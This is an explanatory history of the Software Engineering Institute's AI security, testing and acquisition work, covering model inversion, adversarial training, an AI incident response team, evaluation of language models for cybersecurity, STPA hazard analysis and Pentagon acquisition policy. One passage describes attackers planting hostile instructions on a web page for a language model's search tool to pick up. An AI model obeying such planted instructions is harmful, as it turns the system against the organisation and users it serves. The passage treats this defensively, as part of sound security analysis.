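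A model *reveals* the wrong thing when its answers or its internal numbers disclose information its owner wanted to keep private. An attacker may be able to copy a model by sending it many queries. Another attack, model inversion, reconstructs an image typical of the training data. In one study of a face recognition model, people matched the reconstructed face to the right person more than 80 percent of the time.

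The institute told students that few defenses had proved general and that researchers kept breaking each other's proposals. It advised testers to first state the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge of the system, then adapt the attack to the defense, as a motivated opponent would, and make the results reproducible. Without adapted attacks, a defense that stops only older ones may look much stronger than it is.

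### Nathan VanHoudnos and defenses that conflict

Nathan VanHoudnos led a project called Train, but Verify from fiscal year 2020 to 2022. According to the 2021 review, the project started from the problem that a defender has to enforce every security rule, while an attacker needs to break only one. Most research had dealt with one rule at a time, but some Defense Department systems trained on sensitive data and made high-stakes decisions, so they had to both keep that data private and resist manipulation. The project aimed to train models that enforced at least two rules and to test them against realistic attackers. The team also released Juneberry, a tool that automates training and comparing many models on many datasets.

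Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, examined how the two rules might conflict. They studied *adversarial training*, a leading defense against altered images. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make with small changes:

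minimise over models *f*: average of [ maximum over changes *δ* no larger than *ε* of error(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and *ε* is the largest change allowed. Helland and VanHoudnos showed that, for small changes, this is roughly equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on how steeply the error rises as the pixels change. The penalty makes the model smoother, so slightly altering an image affects the model's output less.

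They compared two models of the same design, one with adversarial training and one without, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They started with a picture of a bird and altered its pixels step by step to push each model's answer towards "ship." The picture still looked like a noisy bird when altered for the ordinary model, but gradually came to look like a ship when altered for the adversarially trained one. This revealed a recognisable picture of what the adversarially trained model had learned, which is roughly the goal of a model inversion attack. Weaker smoothing gave less protection and less recognisable pictures.

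Helland and VanHoudnos called this a potential trade-off and described their evidence as qualitative. They did not measure a privacy loss, but assumed that some privacy attack would work if someone could extract recognisable patterns from a model without using its training data.

Later evidence supports them. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) compared 13 kinds of image model, including nine with privacy defenses, two with adversarial training and one with no defense. Under standard tests, several seemed to avoid the trade-off. When the researchers adapted the attack and changed how they scored the results, leakage of training images followed robustness much more closely, with a fit of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. The study covers models that recognize faces, so the link may be weaker for other data. The researchers say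 it is still an open question whether a practical defense can avoid the trade-off.

A program office may not always face that choice. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that current defenses are expensive and reduce accuracy, and that other design choices may remove the danger. For instance, a car could check its camera against a map of known stop signs, so that stickers alone would not fool it. This argument fits the SEI's insistence on engineering the whole system. Such checks help less when there is no second source of information, as with a vehicle that nobody has seen before.

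### The AI security incident response team

In November 2023 the SEI announced an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) to analyse threats and flaws in AI systems, respond to incidents, and research ways to reduce the damage. Its work ranges from consumer products to critical infrastructure and defense, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team handles conventional cyberattacks on AI systems, attacks on the models themselves, and combinations of the two.

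The CERT Division, which has long handled software flaws, runs the team. Lauren McIlvenny, the division's director of threat analysis, presented the work in the Software Engineering Institute's *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024). She and Gregory Touhill, the head of the division, had already spoken at the RSA Conference, a large security event, about the team's first months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

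Anyone who finds a flaw in an AI system can report it to the CERT Coordination Center, the part of the institute that collects reports of ordinary software flaws. Staff from the center and the response team review the report, and can then work with the affected companies on a fix and on when to make the flaw public. In 2026 another route opened through FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Carnegie Mellon researchers helped build. It can pass reports to the center's online platform, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

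This process works best when a particular company can repair a particular product, but some AI flaws can't be fixed that way. Turri and colleagues cite a 2020 notice in the coordination center's database, in which VanHoudnos and three co-authors warned that attackers could make classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, give whatever wrong answer they chose. No single vendor could patch this flaw. The response team can still warn users and help vendors limit the consequences, but the repair may depend on research like VanHoudnos's.

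### Testing language models with OpenAI

Security teams were also considering large language models as assistants, and attackers could use the same models. In 2024 Jeff Gennari, Shing-hon Lau and Samuel Perl of the SEI worked with Joel Parish and Girish Sastry of OpenAI on a paper, *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks*. The paper contains 14 recommendations, according to OODA Loop's *Two Emergent and Sophisticated Approaches to LLM Implementation in Cybersecurity*.

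They objected mainly to evaluating models with exams. An early study had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, did extremely well on a common exam in penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Perl said in Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways to Evaluate Large Language Models for Cybersecurity* that "an LLM might know a lot," but factual recall is not enough. A model could define every type of attack and still fail to find a weak machine on a network.

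The paper therefore favoured tests built on real tasks. According to OODA Loop, it also recommended trying several current models, or limiting the conclusions to the model tested, and considering the best and worst cases. Evaluators should also say whether they are measuring capability or risk. A test can show that a model can find a certain flaw, but to judge the risk, evaluators also need to know who might use the model, against what target, and what that person could do without it.

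OpenAI had a commercial interest in how others would judge its models, which is relevant to the institute's claim to be independent of vendors. The advice does not obviously favour the company, since task-based tests are harder to pass than exams. Evaluators have since moved towards task-based tests, and commonly have models solve hacking-competition problems or attack simulated networks.

### Whether calibrated trust settles who is responsible

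Even if CaTE succeeds and a commander knows exactly how far to rely on an armed drone, the commander could still order an unlawful attack with it, such as one likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Measuring trust also does not determine who is responsible if the drone hits the wrong vehicle.

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College's press, treats these matters separately. It bases the use of lethal autonomous weapons on certification, authority, restriction and accountability. The center's measurements would help mainly with certification. Deveraux also argues that policy should define appropriate human judgment throughout an engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. On that view, an operator's trust is only a small part of the human role. In 2019, states in the UN talks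 on such weapons agreed that "human responsibility" for the use of force must remain (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). That principle does not specify how to divide the responsibility among designers, testers, commanders and operators.

SEI authors have the material for a good reply to anyone who thinks the center's work is irrelevant. Turri and colleagues write that testing upholds ethical principles and may also be a legal requirement, and the institute's earlier guidance called for records that tie each result to a model version. A commander who does not know how often a drone mistakes a bus for a truck cannot properly judge whether an attack is lawful. An investigator also needs those records, and needs to find out what the operator knew about the drone's limits. Measurement is necessary for both decisions, but the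 law and the chain of command have to settle them.

It also leaves a risk that studying operators will shift blame onto them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group ARI, argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system is in the field. The group wants certification before the government awards a contract, with a record of known failures. A soldier who knows that a drone is right seven times in ten can decide when to use it, but only its designers and buyers could have made it more accurate.

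## Faster adoption and a change of director, 2025 to 2026

### A renewed contract and a sponsor in a hurry

On 23 June 2025 the Defense Department renewed Carnegie Mellon's contract to run the institute for another five years, according to PR Newswire's *U.S. Government Renews Mission for CMU's Software Engineering Institute* (2025). Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* lists the institute's achievements, which include helping to establish AI engineering and contributing to the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of Pentagon rules for buying software in small, frequent releases.

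Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made that pathway the department's preferred route for software in March 2025. *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* (O'Hearn and Smith, 2026) explains that it replaced rules the department had designed for hardware, with infrequent major reviews and no fixed way to hear from users. Under the pathway, a program has to show that its software is fit for operational use within a year of first committing development money. The institute helped design and pilot the pathway's rules after a 2019 study, well before the current administration demanded faster buying.

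The demands grew on 7 November 2025, when the department released an acquisition strategy meant to remove bureaucratic hurdles and speed up the adoption of AI and other technologies. Three memoranda followed on 9 January 2026, setting what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. In the strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) stated its aim as "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance."

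Hegseth was blunter in a speech three days later, naming test and evaluation among the barriers the department now treated as "operational risks," along with data sharing, contracting and the security approval needed to run a system on military networks. "We are blowing up these barriers," he said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He had set up a team that could waive non-statutory requirements and take other delays to the deputy secretary. A Barrier Removal Board with the same waiver power would meet monthly, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

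A non-statutory requirement is a rule that the department made for itself. The team cannot waive a test that Congress requires, but the department's ethical principles for AI and much of its testing guidance are its own policy. The team is part of the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, which sponsors the SEI and helped launch its center for calibrated trust. The same office therefore pays for research on how to test military AI and can waive some of the tests.

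### What the institute told buyers

In the Software Engineering Institute's *Delivering Next-Generation AI Capabilities* (2025), a podcast released that September, Gaston discussed testing, the value of hands-on experience with AI systems, and the government's need to keep working with industry. In its episode description, the institute calls AI transformational but limited in "challenging operational settings." The institute's *AI for the Warfighter* (2026), a podcast with Carol Smith and Brigid O'Hearn, addressed the November strategy. The institute introduced it by arguing that getting AI to troops "requires disciplined AI Engineering." Smith leads human-centered research in the AI Division, and O'Hearn leads the institute's work on software modernization policy.

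Both have also published detailed advice. In *Augmenting Intelligence*, Smith (2025) gave Navy buyers a quick way to choose a system. They first work out what problem they have, how risky the setting is, and whether the training data resembles the conditions where people will use the system. The institute learned the value of the last check from its own small experiment, in which a model trained to find tanks in lush country was no use in a desert.

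The team then gives a product or prototype to its intended users, in their normal workplace and with only a short introduction. The users try to complete their main tasks and judge whether the system is working properly. If they can't, or if they find it untrustworthy, the team drops the product and tries the next one.

This is a cheap way to catch a confusing product before the government has spent much on it. It is less likely to catch rare errors, because a few users may see none in a short trial and come away too confident, a risk Smith herself warns about. She also limits the advice to moderate-risk uses such as planning and spotting anomalies, and calls it "not appropriate" for robotics or weapons. Her claim that a new AI system is unlikely to affect cybersecurity directly is hard to reconcile with the institute's other work, since her own division studies tampered models and the CERT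 Division runs an AI security response team.

O'Hearn and Smith's 2026 paper, written with their colleague Rita Creel, adds practices from a workshop that the institute held in 2025. Among other things, they advise buyers to:

- run a pilot with troops in realistic conditions before issuing a contract
- choose separate tools that each do one job well, to avoid depending on a single vendor
- watch for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as incoming data moves away from the training data
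- plan for the failures that even a good model will have

Two of the other recommendations are hard to meet with current technology. O'Hearn and Smith tell buyers to disregard any system its vendor calls a black box, and to expect an explanation of how the model makes decisions. Vendors can describe a language model's training and data, but nobody can yet fully explain how it arrives at a particular answer. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude the models the department most wants to use. O'Hearn and Smith also want a system to warn its users when drift has degraded it, but, as with calibration, the system may not be able to detect this until someone supplies the correct answers.

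The paper generally holds that the existing software process "can accommodate" AI, with some changes. Lugo and Davis (2026) treat that as an open question in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, because the data and models behind AI keep changing. The institute's own guidance was also incomplete. In April 2026, three months after Hegseth's speech, a guide to buying AI was still only planned for its collection of software acquisition resources.

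### Looking for hazards in the whole system

A buyer can follow all of this advice and still end up with a good model in a dangerous system. To address this, data scientists in the CERT Division have been promoting System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for hazards in how software, equipment and people interact. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the general procedure, which engineers had used on safety-critical systems before anyone applied it to language models.

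*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) applies this analysis to a tool for military planners. A single planning order can run to more than 100 pages, and a language model that answered questions about it might save staff a lot of time. The analysis starts with a harm and works back to the behaviour that could cause it. The details here are illustrative.

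1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts name what they want to prevent, such as deaths caused by a bad plan. They then name the conditions that could lead to it. Here the hazard is that staff make a planning decision based on wrong information.
2. **The control structure.** They draw a diagram of who directs what, and what feedback comes back. An officer questions the model, the model answers from a stored copy of the order, the officer drafts a plan, and a commander approves it. The feedback includes the passages that the model cites.
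3. **Unsafe actions.** For each action in the diagram, they ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to do it at all, to do it at the wrong time, or to stop too soon or carry on too long. The model might omit a restriction on artillery fire, invent one, answer before an amendment has reached it, or list three restrictions out of five.
4. **Causes and constraints.** They work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write rules for the design that would prevent it.

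Suppose headquarters amends the order at noon, but the software doesn't reload its documents until midnight. At three in the afternoon an officer asks about artillery, and the model quotes the old order accurately. Every component has worked as designed, but the plan is wrong. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the fault because the answer matches the document the model was given. The analysts could require the software to withhold answers about any order with a pending amendment, and testers could check that it does.

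In an April 2026 webcast, the Software Engineering Institute made the same point about complex systems in general, which can fail through design flaws and unsafe interactions even when no component breaks. The institute also uses a version of the method for security. Its 2025 podcast *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* gives the example of an organisation that runs a language model on its own computers. Attackers can leave hostile instructions on a web page and wait for the model's search tool to find them, so the danger comes from connecting the model to the web.

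The security version addresses a complaint about red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. In slides from March 2026, the Software Engineering Institute (2026) reported that its researchers had found two weaknesses in generative AI red teaming in 2025, compared with cybersecurity red teaming: testers concentrated on attacking the model instead of the whole system, and they did not connect their attacks to real-world harm. An STPA team starts with the harm and has to draw the whole system, so it is less likely to make either mistake.

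The method does not give the probability of a hazard, so a team still needs tests to find out how often the model omits a restriction. It also depends on the diagram, because analysts won't ask what happens before the midnight reload if the diagram leaves it out. Past accidents can help them notice such gaps. In slides from September 2025, the Software Engineering Institute (2025) reported that an analysis of 100 AI incidents, covering tangible harms and near misses, had found seven kinds of loss. Analysts can start from that list, though it doesn't show that STPA would have prevented the incidents.

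### The AI Adoption Maturity Model

In June 2026 the institute and the consulting firm Accenture released a framework that grades organisations, as the institute's earlier maturity models did. Ipek Ozkaya, who co-wrote the 2019 practices, led the work from the Software Solutions Division, not Gaston's division.

The AI Adoption Maturity Model has five levels: exploratory, implemented, aligned, scaled and future-ready. Assessors look at an organisation's capabilities in eight areas: strategy, workforce and culture, workflow redesign, risk and governance, data, engineering, operations, and dealings with outside partners. The results give the organisation a baseline and show where it is weak. Ozkaya said organisations must ask "what AI should do for the enterprise," as well as what it can do.

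The developers interviewed more than two dozen executives, surveyed nearly 600 practitioners, and reviewed more than 100 earlier efforts to measure AI maturity, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework*. Several Fortune 500 companies then took part in pilots. A manager at a Bosch subsidiary said its pilot had confirmed that the company was heading in the right direction and helped it set priorities.

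The interviews and surveys are a reasonable basis for choosing what to measure. Accenture's strategy chief said that the pilots had "validated" the model, but the announcement contains no evidence that organisations at higher levels get better results from AI. To test this, researchers would have to score many organisations, follow them for a few years and compare how their projects turned out. Accenture sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if clients want a higher score.

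The announcement opens with the figure that 95 percent of companies report little or no return from AI. Like the institute's 85 percent figure in 2021, this is not evidence that the institute's remedy works. A high maturity level, as with CMMI, would be only indirect evidence about any particular weapon or intelligence tool.

### Whether speed and assurance conflict

SEI staff argue that good engineering makes adoption faster. O'Hearn and Smith point out that early feedback from users allows changes while they are still cheap, and that a pilot can stop a bad purchase before the contract is signed. Smith presents her user trials as a way for the Navy to field effective systems more quickly. Defense testers have made a related argument. According to the announcement for *Current Guidance for Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Defense Department webinar (Sparrow and Jordan, 2025),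 rigorous testing matters more as the department speeds up its use of AI.

Hegseth treats at least some testing as a cause of delay. His under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era." They argue that a slow process also puts troops at a disadvantage, because they go without a useful tool while an opponent may already have one. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano report that Michael has also said the department historically used too little AI. Annett and Giordano argue that the department's plans, which include putting the commercial model Grok on its classified networks, amount to a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority."

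How far the two aims conflict depends largely on how rare and how serious the failures are. If a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For testers to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, that chance has to be no more than 5 percent, which works out at roughly:

*n* = 3 / *p*

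About 300 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials, in conditions that resemble real use. Simulation can provide some of these quickly, but live trials with soldiers and drones are much slower. A team that updates its model every month also has to determine how much of last month's evidence still applies.

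The SEI's argument is convincing for a tool that summarises routine documents, because users can spot many of the mistakes, the harm is usually small, and a buyer can learn a lot from a few weeks of trials. For an armed drone, the evidence takes longer to collect and a mistake may be irreversible, so a deadline can force a commander to choose between waiting and accepting an unmeasured risk. Smith excludes weapons from her quick method, which implies as much. Hegseth's complaint is strongest against tests that repeat earlier work or provide no information about the mission, and removing those would reduce assurance only slightly. But a power to waive requirements because they slow delivery could also remove useful tests.

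### How the division is described

Some of the words that the institute and others use for the AI Division's work have varied.

| Source | Qualities named |
|---|---|
| Software Engineering Institute, undated biography of Gaston | reliable, responsible, safe, fair, transparent |
| Software Engineering Institute, podcast description, September 2025 | reliable, secure |
| Carnegie Mellon University, notice of Nielsen's departure, February 2026 | reliable, secure, scalable |
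| Carnegie Mellon University, notice for the director's job, 2026 | reliable, responsible, safe, transparent |
| INSA, profile of Gaston, 2026 | reliable, robust, secure |

These differences in wording are weak evidence of a retreat from ethics under a new administration. "Fair" appears only in the undated biography, and the INSA profile has none of the words most closely associated with responsible AI, but the university kept "responsible," "safe" and "transparent" when it advertised for a director in 2026. "Robust and secure" was already the name of one of the institute's three pillars in 2021. Profiles and job notices also have different authors and audiences, and people often copy such text from older pages.

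The wording can show how the institute and the university present the division to a particular audience, but not whether the division has stopped studying fairness or changed how it tests systems. Project lists, budgets and technical guidance would be better evidence of that, and in 2026 O'Hearn and Smith still advised buyers to put trustworthy systems first.

### From Nielsen to Brown

Nielsen announced in February 2026 that he would step down after more than two decades, and agreed to stay until the university found a successor. He said the institute's strength had always been "its ability to evolve as technology and national needs change." In *Leadership, Legacy, and the Power of Mentors* (2026), a Software Engineering Institute podcast released in April, he looked back on his time at the institute and talked about encouraging scientists and engineers to do their best work.

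In its job notice, the university described a more outward-looking role. It wanted a director with a "sustained, visible presence" among senior defense officials. The director would have to keep their trust despite frequent turnover and help them deliver software and AI "at speed." The university also asked for a commitment to independence and objective analysis, which may be harder to keep while winning the confidence of a sponsor in a hurry.

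The university named Jason M. Brown to the post on 2 November. The institute's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presented the appointment as the next chapter in helping the country use rapid advances in software, cybersecurity and AI. The INSA profile still listed Gaston as director of the AI Division that August.
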